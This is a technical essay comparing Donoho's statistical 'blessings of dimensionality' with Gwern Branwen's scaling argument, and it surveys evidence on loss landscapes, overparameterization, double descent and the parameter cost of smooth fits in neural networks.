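# "Blessings of dimensionality" in Gwern Branwen's case for scaling neural networks

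## What Donoho meant by the phrase and what Gwern changed

The curse of dimensionality is that many problems need exponentially more search, samples or computation as they gain variables. A blessing of dimensionality is any way in which a problem becomes easier or more regular as its dimension grows. The statistician David Donoho discussed the two together in August 2000, in a lecture at a meeting on the mathematical challenges of the new century. Twenty years later, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used the second phrase in an essay on neural networks. He had observed that very large networks, given very large amounts of data, work better than small ones. Donoho and Gwern were counting different things, and judging the claim about neural networks requires knowing what each of them counted.

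A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with examples, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and gradually changes the parameters to reduce it. A model generalizes if it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on. It overfits if it matches its training examples closely, including noise and coincidences, but does badly on new ones. In a neural network, the parameters are mostly weights on the connections between layers of simple units.

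Three quantities could be called the "dimension" or size of such a problem. The data dimension, d, is the number of variables in each example. The parameter count, p, is the number of adjustable values in the model. The sample size, n, is the number of training examples. If a network sorts pictures of handwritten digits that are 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. With one intermediate layer of 100 units and ten outputs, the network has 79,510 parameters. Increasing that layer to 1,000 units raises p to 795,010 without changing d or n.

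### Bellman's curse

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with coining the word "curse" for this problem in 1957. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, retold Bellman's argument with a grid. Suppose we want the lowest value of a function on a cube with sides of length 1, and we try every point of a grid with spacing 1/10. The grid has 10^10 points in 10 dimensions and 10^20 in 20 dimensions. A computer that checks a billion points a second finishes the smaller grid in ten seconds and the larger one in about 3,000 years. If we know only that the function is Lipschitz (its value changes no faster than some fixed multiple of the distance moved), finding the minimum to within ε in d dimensions takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. Donoho gave the same count for approximating such a function everywhere and for integrating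 it.

Learning from data has its own version. Suppose an outcome depends on d variables through an unknown Lipschitz function f, and one has n noisy observations from which to form an estimate f̂. Whatever method one uses, for some such function the average squared error obeys

E(f̂ − f)² ≥ C · n^(−2/(2+d)),

where C is a constant. The exponent shrinks toward zero as d grows, so extra data buys less and less. To halve this lower limit on the error one must multiply n by 2^((2+d)/2). That is a factor of 4 when d is 2, 64 when d is 10, and 2,048 when d is 20. At d = 100 it is about 2 × 10^15.

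These are worst-case results that assume only that the function is Lipschitz smooth, so we can infer little from them about functions with more structure. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) recall in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* that Bellman attributed the problem to "a demand for too much information".

### Donoho's three blessings

Donoho was writing about statistical tables with one row for each individual and one column for each variable. His classical example, the Framingham Heart Study, had about 25,000 rows and 100 columns. Newer tables were wide, with columns for thousands of genes but rows for only a few patients with the disease in question. His blessings concern what happens as d, the number of columns, grows.

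He began with concentration of measure, the fact that a smooth function of many independent variables is almost always close to its average. Let X be a list of d independent draws from the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f be a Lipschitz function of the whole list. Then

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| > t) ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂t²),

and for a given Lipschitz limit the constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on d. Each variable can push the result only a little, and the pushes mostly cancel.

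The length of the list, read as a vector, shows the effect. Its squared length is the sum of the squares of d Gaussian draws. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length itself is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.7. Donoho's text gives a limit with a spread of 1, which is slightly too wide. The spread stays at about 0.7 while the length keeps growing. At d = 100 the length is about 10 and varies by 7%; at d = 1,000,000 it is about 1,000 and varies by 0.07%. The absolute value of a single Gaussian draw varies by about 75% of its average.

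The same arithmetic also produces a curse. The distance between two such random points is about √(2d), with the same relative variation, so at d = 1,000,000 all the points are almost equally far apart and a point's "nearest neighbor" is hardly nearer than any other point. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, call the blessing and the curse two sides of one coin because concentration simplifies the geometry of the data but can also make searching for similar items useless.

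Donoho applied concentration mainly to the problem of choosing a few useful variables from a great many candidates. If all d candidates are pure noise, each will still show some accidental relation to the outcome. Measured in standard errors, these relations behave like d Gaussian draws, and the largest is on average less than √(2 log d), which is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 5.3 for a million. A statistician can therefore add a penalty of 2σ² log d for every variable the model includes, where σ² is the variance of the noise, and few accidental relations will improve the fit enough to outweigh it. An older rule used a fixed penalty of 2σ² per variable. The logarithmic penalty rises from 9.2σ² at 100 candidates to 27.6σ² at a million, so it only triples when the number of candidates grows ten-thousandfold. Donoho called this slow growth fortunate, because faster growth would have made automatic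 selection hopeless.

High dimension is a blessing here because it makes the behavior of noise predictable enough for a statistician to exclude most of the variables. Donoho was not recommending larger models, and he warned in the same passage that leaving many irrelevant variables in a regression can easily give very poor results.

The next item on his list, dimension asymptotics, makes the mathematician's work easier because some quantities have no usable formula at moderate d but a simple one as d goes to infinity. Donoho's example was the variance of a dataset along the direction in which it spreads most, which helps to test whether the variables are related. Exact results from the 1950s assume a fixed d and a growing n, and fail when the two grow together. The statistician Iain Johnstone let both go to infinity in a fixed ratio and obtained an approximation that Donoho reported to be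 useful at d as small as 5.

The last blessing, approach to the continuum, applies when the variables are samples of one underlying curve or image. An instrument that records a spectrum at 1,000 wavelengths produces ten times as many variables as one that records 100, but neighboring readings are nearly the same, and the analysis comes to resemble that of a smooth curve. Donoho worked this out for a random path fixed at zero at both ends, where the main patterns of variation approach sine waves as the sampling gets finer.

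### The phrase before and after the lecture

Others saw high dimension as a help before Donoho did. Gorban and Tyukin credit Kainen, who in 1997 collected examples in which high dimension made computation easier and suggested that geometry was the reason. They trace the underlying idea to nineteenth-century physics, where a few simple laws about quantities such as pressure describe a gas well because it has an enormous number of particles.

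The statistician Andrew Gelman seems to have come up with the phrase on his own. In 2006 he came across Donoho's talk and wrote, in *High-dimensional data analysis*, that he was disappointed Donoho had "scooped" him. Gelman's argument, which he reposted in *The blessing of dimensionality* (2026), is close to the continuum point. He argues that more predictors are more data, and that in real problems they have names, orderings and groups that a model can use; for example, a spectrum at 100 wavelengths is better than one at 50.

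Gorban and colleagues tested a blessing of this sort in practice by adding a small component to a pedestrian-detection network to catch its false alarms. The network describes each image internally with 4,096 numbers, which they compressed to between 50 and 2,000. When they kept more than 87, a single linear unit removed 25 false alarms without affecting the network's performance on its training set. With 50 or fewer, the unit could not separate the false alarms perfectly. More dimensions made the task easier, while the network itself stayed the same size. They also caution that many of the theorems in this area assume independent draws from simple distributions, an assumption that real data do not meet.

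Kenneth Church, a researcher in language processing, explicitly connected Donoho to large neural networks in *Emerging trends* (2022). He asked why the curse of dimensionality had not stopped networks from growing, and cited Donoho for the idea that a large number of dimensions, d, can also be a blessing. He then turned to work by the mathematician Weinan E. If one approximates a function with linear pieces on a grid, the error shrinks like p^(−2/d), where p is the number of parameters, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(d/2) times as many parameters. E's group replaced the grid with a kind of random sampling and proved an error bound for certain networks that does not depend on d. Church notes that the bound applies to two-layer networks and covers only the gap between the true function and the best one the network could represent. It does not include errors from limited data or imperfect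 training.

Donoho commented on an earlier result of this type in 2000. Andrew Barron had shown in 1993 that, for a certain class of functions, the error of an approximation with m terms falls like m^(−1/2) at any d, and people said that he had "cracked" the curse. Donoho replied that functions must be smoother to belong to the class as d rises, so the problem gets easier by definition. He then partly withdrew this objection, because some functions in classes like Barron's are not even continuous and it seems odd to call them smooth. Either way, a bound that does not depend on d means that high-dimensional data need not do harm. Church's conjecture that networks "thrive on scale" is stronger and goes beyond what E's theorem shows. His list of what counts as scale includes parameters, problem dimension, training data and the number of authors on a paper.

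### Gwern's sentence

Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) two years before Church's column, in response to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting network with 175 billion parameters. He says that GPT-3 has handicaps, but that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) benefits from an "unreasonably effective blessing of dimensionality". He means that "just simply training a big model on a lot of data" brings out better properties. His example is meta-learning, the ability to learn a new task from a few examples, which nobody had built into the network's design.

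A big model means large p and a lot of data means large n, but nothing in the sentence concerns d. Dimension comes up again in Gwern's suggestion that a big network contains a vast number of sub-models, but the "extremely high-dimensional abstract space" there is a space of models, not of measurements. The adjective also suggests that he didn't have d in mind. Elsewhere in the essay he uses "the unreasonable effectiveness of data", a stock phrase about sample size, and he seems to have combined it with the one about dimension.

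Gwern writes "blessing of dimensionality" only in passing, and in the singular. He defines and relies on a different term, "blessings of scale", which means that a network learns faster, better and more stably as the network, the computing power, the data or the problem gets bigger. His examples vary different items on that list. Variational autoencoders, a type of image generator that had long lagged behind its rivals, caught up when researchers made them very deep, which is a change in p. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that trains on hundreds of levels learns them one by one and gets worse at others, while an agent that trains on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen. The improvement comes from the number and variety of examples, and p need not change. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained more stably when each update drew on millions of examples, which is mostly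 a matter of computing power.

Donoho's penalty on extra variables is compatible with Gwern's enthusiasm for extra parameters because the two apply to different cases. Donoho's warning is about linear regression, where each variable adds one coefficient, so d and p rise together while n stays fixed. Gwern's networks gain parameters and examples together, while the number of variables in each example can stay the same.

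The essay does not show whether Gwern took the phrase from Donoho, whom it never names. It links to an encyclopedia passage on the blessing of dimensionality that discusses Donoho's lecture. Gwern's website also holds a copy of a statistics blog post, *A blessing of dimensionality often observed in high-dimensional data sets*, though the essay does not link to it. The post's argument is about d. If you take a million measurements on the same ten people, many of the measurements will be correlated, because everything related to sex, for example, divides the ten people in the same way. Gwern could have met the older sense in either place or, like Gelman, come up with the phrase himself.

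People still mix up these quantities. In 2026 Gelman reposted his argument in reply to a reader who had marveled at how much nuance a language model can express in a vector of about 14,000 dimensions. A commenter objected that the figure was wrong by eight or nine orders of magnitude, since the largest models have over a trillion parameters. Another pointed out that a model's parameter count is separate from the length of its vectors: GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the vectors it passes from layer to layer have 12,288 entries. The term "scale" is also imprecise. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that since GPT-3 the industry has used "scaling" at different times for parameters, computing power, data and the length of a model's reasoning, though clear mathematical laws connect only model size, the amount of data from a fixed source, and the loss.

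Donoho's mathematics does not automatically apply when the phrase is moved from d to p. Concentration of measure, in the form he used, needs variables that are independent of one another. A network's parameters are usually set independently at random before training, but training then adjusts them jointly to fit the same data. A blessing in p therefore needs a separate argument. The blessing might lie in the search for low loss, where a point that looks like a local minimum may be a saddle point from which the loss can still fall in another direction, or in the kind of solution that training a large network produces.

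## Why larger networks can be easier to optimize

Gwern's blessings of scale include faster and more stable training. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives examples from around 2020. Researchers could train very large models with simple algorithms such as Adam, because the complicated ones lost their advantages as batches (the sets of examples used for each update) grew. Gwern also cites OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system that huge batches stabilized, and BigGAN, an image generator that benefited from unusually large batches and stabilized when trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection.

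Gwern describes a possible mechanism elsewhere on his website, in the *'NN sparsity' directory*. Engineers can often shrink a trained network a great deal without hurting its performance, yet they typically can't train the smaller network from scratch, so a good small solution exists but training fails to find it. He writes that a common explanation involves the loss landscape, which is the training loss plotted against all p parameters. On this explanation, large networks have smoother landscapes, while a small network may get "trapped" because it has no free parameters to let it slip around an obstacle.

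### Minima and saddle points

Gradient descent is the basic method for moving down this surface. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each parameter, and every update takes a small step against it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one batch at a time. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which lengthens steps where the surface is nearly flat.

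The updates stop at a critical point, where every slope is zero. If the surface curves upward in every direction, the point is a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point overall. If it curves upward in some directions and downward in others, the point is a saddle point, like the origin of x² − y². A network with p parameters has p perpendicular directions to check. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only one critical point in 2^p would be a minimum. That is one in 4 when p is 2, and about one in a million when p is 20. In a network with millions of parameters, almost every critical point should then have at least one direction that curves downward.

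Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) took a more careful version of this argument from physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. On certain random surfaces, critical points with higher error have a larger share of downward directions. Critical points far above the lowest error are almost all saddles, and almost all local minima have an error close to the lowest.

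They tested this on small networks that classified images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They found critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima, starting it both near the paths of earlier training runs and from random weights. The points lay along a rising curve, with more downward directions at higher error, as the theory predicted. This supports the link between error and curvature in small networks, but it does not show how the number of bad minima changes as p grows.

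Dauphin and colleagues argued that broad plateaus surround the saddles and that gradient descent crosses these plateaus very slowly. They did not conclude that size makes training easy. On their smallest network, all the algorithms tested did about equally well. As the network grew, stochastic gradient descent fell further behind a more complicated method they had designed to escape saddles. On a network with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0, and the new method then brought the error down to 0.57. These results go against the idea that simple optimizers suffice at scale, though the simple optimizer tested was not Adam.

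### A function with a million minima

A simple example shows that dimension alone can't make optimization easy. Take a function g of one variable that has two dips with a hump between them, and let one dip be deeper than the other by 1. Now define a loss with p parameters as

L(x₁, …, x_p) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_p).

A point is critical if every coordinate sits in a dip or on a hump, and it is a minimum if every coordinate sits in a dip. That gives 3^p critical points and 2^p minima.

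| p | Critical points | Minima | Share that are minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 | 0.03% |

The share of minima shrinks toward zero while their number grows rapidly, and only one of them is the best. Gradient descent with small steps moves each coordinate into the dip on its own side of the hump. If a random start is equally likely to fall on either side, a run at p = 20 has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching the best minimum and on average ends 10 units above it. At p = 1,000,000, it ends about 500,000 units too high, with a standard deviation of only 500. Here, concentration of measure makes a bad result almost certain.

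The coin-toss argument fails because gradient descent doesn't pick critical points at random. It moves downhill, so it tends to end in minima however rare they are. Its chance of ending in a bad minimum depends on how many starting points lead to one.

The same trick works on any loss that has local minima. Adding a wavy function of one new parameter, with k dips, multiplies the number of minima by k. Nobody trains functions like these, and the parameters of a real network interact, but then the interaction is what helps, and a large p is not enough to establish that it does. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* that even for simple networks the number of local optima can grow exponentially with p.

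### Paths between solutions

Garipov and colleagues also found evidence that real networks differ from the sum above. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and found that the loss was high on a straight line between the two solutions. Halfway between two networks of one design, the test error reached 90% on a task with ten categories, which is no better than guessing. When they put a single bend in the line and trained the bend's position to lower the average loss along the path, the loss stayed almost constant from one network to the other.

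Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths by laying a chain of points between two solutions and letting it settle toward lower loss. A deeper and better design reduced the barrier, the rise in training loss along the path, much more than extra width did. On the ten-category task, widening a network with one convolutional layer from 12 channels to 96 lowered the barrier from 0.095 to 0.058, while a much deeper network had a barrier of 0.002. On a harder task with 100 categories, the same widening only lowered it from 0.29 to 0.28, while the deeper network had a barrier of 0.017.

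Draxler and colleagues illustrate how extra parameters can let a network move between solutions without passing through worse ones. Their example is a tiny network that computes "exactly one of these two inputs is true", which needs two hidden units. Swapping the two units' roles gives another perfect solution, but every gradual route from one to the other misclassifies some input along the way. Adding a third unit makes an error-free route possible. The spare unit takes over the second unit's role, the second takes over the first's, the first takes over the second's original role, and the spare becomes idle again.

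*Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It estimates barrier heights from how long pairs of random processes on the surface take to meet, and it found that large networks generally had lower barriers than small ones.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for generative models. However, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, tested small language models with 30 to 50 million parameters. For one collection of books, they matched equivalent units in two separately trained models and still found a barrier of 0.34 on the straight line between the models. A path with one bend reduced the barrier to 0.05.

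They also proved that a network's width can affect whether its solutions are connected. In one example with only two hidden units, two standard optimizers, AdamW and Muon, reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. In two-layer networks that are wide enough, the solutions that satisfy AdamW's constraints form a connected set, and so do those that satisfy Muon's, although the two sets need not overlap. But the width that guarantees a connected set for Muon can exceed 10^22 units for 1,000 examples that vary in 10 independent directions.

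Low-loss paths show that good solutions are not isolated, but not that training from a random start will reach one, because the researchers already had the solutions at both ends of each path before they looked for it.

### What extra parameters add

Extra parameters can also create many more exact solutions. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a network that learns to imitate another network that has k hidden units. If the learner also has k hidden units, there are k! exact solutions, which are isolated from one another and differ only in the order of the units. With even one more unit, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and they form a continuous surface.

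*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) calculates the dimension of the surface formed by a network's exact solutions. For a network with one output, p parameters and n training examples, where p is greater than n, the dimension is usually p − n. With b outputs, it is p − bn. The digit classifier with 1,000 hidden units has 795,010 parameters and ten outputs. If it trains on 60,000 images, it has 600,000 outputs to match, so its exact solutions would form a surface of 195,010 dimensions. The theorem assumes smooth units, squared error and data with no special coincidences. Even then the surface may be empty, as *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) notes, and the proof that solutions exist requires the last hidden layer to have more units than there are training examples.

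Having many solutions doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds one. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) reports an experiment in which all 50 networks with 10 hidden units reached essentially zero loss when trained to imitate another network. There are also proofs of convergence for very wide networks, and the main step is short.

Let r be the list of errors on n examples, with one output each, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes, with n rows and p columns. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the errors change at the rate

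dr/dt = −JJᵀr.

If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above some positive number λ, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). Training meets no bad minimum, because Jᵀr is zero only when r is zero. This requires p to be at least n. With fewer parameters, there is always some combination of errors that no small change to the parameters can reduce.

The sum of dips is a poor model of an overparameterized network because each new parameter adds a term that only that parameter can lower. In an overparameterized network, many parameters can help to fit each example.

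However, J changes during training. The proofs limit this change by making the network so wide that each weight needs to move only slightly. They typically also assume suitably scaled random initial weights, a small learning rate and distinct inputs, and the width they require can grow as a high power of n. Under these conditions, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and its hidden units barely change what they compute. Real networks usually lie in a less extreme range, which *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* says is less well understood in theory.

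Language models may not even satisfy the first condition. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 983 million tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 20 to 30 per parameter. The guarantee for p ≥ n therefore can't explain why those models trained well.

### Whether bigger is more stable

Gwern's two examples give mixed support to the claim about stability. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's experiment on batch size measured training speed rather than stability. Batches of 983,000 time steps reached a given skill in about 40% as many updates as batches of 123,000. Each update used eight times as much data, so the larger batches needed about three times as much data in total. Their benefit came from averaging out noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) estimates that the gradient in the full game was so noisy that batches of around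 10 million or more could still be useful. None of this required a larger network, and OpenAI also limited the size of individual gradients.

Scaling up BigGAN made training faster but less stable. BigGAN pairs a network that generates images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, found that making the batch eight times larger improved a standard quality score by 46%, but training collapsed after 732,000 updates, while smaller batches had lasted a million. In their final design, a version with 158 million parameters scored higher than one with 71 million, 99 against 87, but lasted 165,000 updates on average instead of 371,000. A penalty that prevented collapse lowered the score by 45%. Training on JFT-300M was stable, as Gwern said, but that is a benefit of more data.

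Whether larger networks learn faster also depends on the unit of measurement. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern makes the narrower claim that larger models reduce the loss more per data point. But each data point requires more computation in a larger model.

Today's large models train reliably partly because engineers change the settings as the models grow. Suppose a unit adds up m inputs of similar size, each multiplied by a random weight. The sum's typical size grows like √m, so the initial weights must shrink like 1/√m to keep it steady. Training updates need a different correction, because the Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If those changes all push the unit's output in the same direction, the output shifts by about ηm. Going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 makes that shift ten times larger unless the layer's learning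 rate falls to a tenth. A set of rules called μP specifies these adjustments, which lets engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

Depth creates its own problem because growth in a signal compounds across layers. A signal that grows by 10% at each layer is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 layers. Designers control this with connections that carry a signal around a layer and with steps that rescale it. Even so, newer models are not always deeper. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, while DeepSeek-V4 has 61 and Kimi K3 has 93.

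## Why larger networks can generalize better

Easier training would be of little use if the network only memorized its examples, as classical statistics predicts a model with too many parameters will do. A very small model underfits because no setting of its parameters matches the real pattern. As the number of parameters grows, the fit improves until the extra parameters start to fit noise. The error on new examples therefore falls and then rises, in a U shape. The statistician Trevor Hastie and his co-authors warn in a standard textbook that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

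### Networks that can memorize but still generalize

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained each design once on the true labels and once on random labels. A network with about 1.65 million parameters matched 100% of its training labels both times. On new pictures, it was 86% accurate after training on the true labels and 10% accurate, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones.

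They got that 86% without regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits. Adding two common forms, a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the pictures, raised it only to 89%. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the network could not have fit the random labels if training could reach only simple functions, regardless of the number of parameters. Some theories limit the gap between training and test error by measuring how well a model can fit random labels. Because these networks fit random labels perfectly, such theories guarantee nothing about their accuracy on the real ones.

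The experiment varied the labels, so we can't use it to determine whether larger networks generalize better than smaller ones. But its results show that parameter count is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes. A plainer network with 1.74 million parameters, slightly more than the first, also fit all the true labels but scored only 52% on new pictures.

### Gwern's sub-models

Something other than a shortage of parameters must steer large networks toward solutions that work on new data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern proposes that a big network contains an enormous number of smaller sub-models, at least one of which probably solves the problem well, while many others overfit. He suggests that the network combines these sub-models as an ensemble, so that the overfitted ones average out and leave a preference for simple solutions.

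Branwen argues that size alone is not enough for a network to generalize, because the sub-models that are quickest to learn are those that memorize examples or pick up superficial features. If the model, data or computing power is too limited, training ends with one of these sub-models. Large and varied data make memorizing harder.

Gwern uses addition as an example. He thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would take up. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so a table of their sums may take less space than the method. But there are a million pairs below 1,000 and 100 million below 10,000. The table has to grow with the number of pairs, while the method stays about the same size. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the data is one that uses the general method.

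Gwern offers all this as a suggestion and calls the questions "heavily debated". The counting in the addition example is sound, but it concerns the amount and variety of data. Extra parameters alone would weaken the pressure to learn the rule, because a larger network can store a larger table. He accepts this when he says that larger models are better if there is enough data and computing power.

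The averaging step is conjecture, although averaging does help elsewhere. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that combining many decision trees, each of which fits its training data almost perfectly, produces a much smoother function than any single tree. Averaging helps to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. Averaging 100 predictors with uncorrelated errors of equal variance cuts the error variance to a hundredth, but only to just over half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The sub-models of one network share weights and training examples, so their errors may cancel much less than Gwern's account requires.

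A network that fits every label also has to fit some of the noise. A commenter on *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, an online explainer, gave the example of a model that predicts temperature from the time of day. If it has memorized the thermometer's error at 8:00 one morning, it will repeat that error at 8:00 on other days.

There is better support for the preference for simple solutions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theory already explains why a model can fit random labels and still generalize. One result he uses says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

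test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here "test error" means the expected error on new data, h is the trained model, and P(h) is a weight that we assign to h before seeing the training data. The weights of all possible models must add up to no more than 1. We can, for example, give a model that compresses to C bits a weight of 2^(−C), so that simpler models get more weight.

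Suppose n is 50,000 and we want 95% confidence. A model that compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A model that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten categories needs about 166,000 bits just for the labels. For that model, the formula adds 107 points to the training error, so the bound guarantees nothing. The parameter count p doesn't appear in the formula. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

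Wilson also reports that larger networks tend to be more compressible after training than smaller ones. One possible reason is that flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, are often simpler and may fill a growing share of the parameter space as p rises. Training would then be more likely to find one. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as conventionally trained ones. This suggests that simple solutions can be common enough to find without an optimizer. Wilson still describes the stronger bias toward simplicity in larger models as an open question.

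### Double descent

If larger models favor simpler fits, test error could start falling again once a model is big enough to fit its data exactly. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern and named it double descent. As the model grows, test error first falls and then rises, following the classical U-shaped curve. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Wilson traces the discovery back to at least 1989.

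Belkin and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave a simple model more and more features, each a fixed, randomly chosen function of the same pixels, so p grew while n and d stayed the same. With 10,000 features, one for each example, the model was useless as a classifier. With more features it improved until it beat the best of the smaller models, and the limiting model, with infinitely many features, did best.

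At the threshold, the model usually has only one exact fit, which may be erratic. With more features it has many, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest coefficients. They also fitted curves through ten points on a line. Increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the overall size of the coefficients, corrected for the number of features, from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

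They saw a similar pattern in a neural network with one hidden layer. With ten outputs and 4,000 training images, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Beyond the threshold, this number kept rising on the training images but fell on new ones, which fits the idea that the larger networks behaved more simply on new images.

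Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern deep networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their main experiments, in which they trained 18-layer image classifiers after deliberately mislabeling 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trained. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect was most prominent when the researchers added wrong labels and weaker when they stopped training early.

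Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, showed that linear regression is enough to produce a second descent. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of p independent features plus noise. Let r² be the strength of the signal (the sum of the squared true weights), σ² the variance of the noise, and γ = p/n. When p exceeds n, choose the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. For large n and p, the excess error (the average squared distance from the true value without noise) approaches

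σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The table uses a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1. Its last column shows the excess error after adding the best possible penalty on the squared weights, a method known as ridge regression.

| γ = p/n | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total | Total with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
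| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Near γ = 1, the model has almost no freedom in how it fits the data, so it needs very large weights to match the noise. With more features, it can fit the same noise with many small weights. But n examples provide information about the true weights along only n of the p directions, so the model misses more of the signal as p grows.

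The second descent, from 10.5 to 3.5, therefore doesn't prove that the largest model is best. The error is only 1 at γ = 0.5. Beyond the threshold, it falls to a minimum of 3.47 at γ = 1.8, then climbs back toward 5, the error from always predicting zero.

The same formula shows how more data can increase the error, an effect that Nakkiran analyzed in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 1,000 features and 500 examples, the error is 3.5. With 909 examples it rises to 10.5, because the number of examples is closer to the number of features. With 2,000 examples it falls to 1.

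Larger models do better if small ones leave out features that matter. Suppose a model leaves out a share (1 + γ)^(−1.5) of the signal. With the same signal and noise, the lowest error is about 4.9 below the threshold and about 4.3 above it. The error reaches that lower minimum at γ = 3.5 and then rises again.

In another case, the largest model is best. Hastie and colleagues assumed that a few hidden variables determine the outcome and that each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each extra feature then gives more information about those variables, and beyond the threshold the error keeps falling as p grows. This resembles Gelman's point that more predictors are more data. Here, as in Donoho's regressions, d and p rise together, so a benefit that seems to come from p may come from d. The experiment with random features avoids this problem because all the features come from the same pixels.

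### Smooth fits and adversarial examples

A model can fit all its training data and still change its answer abruptly between similar inputs. Adversarial examples exploit this by altering an input, such as a photograph, in ways that may be too small for a person to notice but that make a network give the wrong answer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it.

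Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, its fastest rate of change. If the model's average squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by some amount ε, then, apart from logarithmic factors, L is at least about

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

To keep L constant as the problem grows, p must be at least about n × d, whereas fitting n values without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters.

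In outline, the proof takes random labels of +1 or −1 and considers one fixed, smooth function. Concentration of measure keeps the function close to its average on most inputs, so it can't often equal both +1 and −1. At least one of those values has a probability below about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent very roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so it is unlikely to contain one that fits all the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

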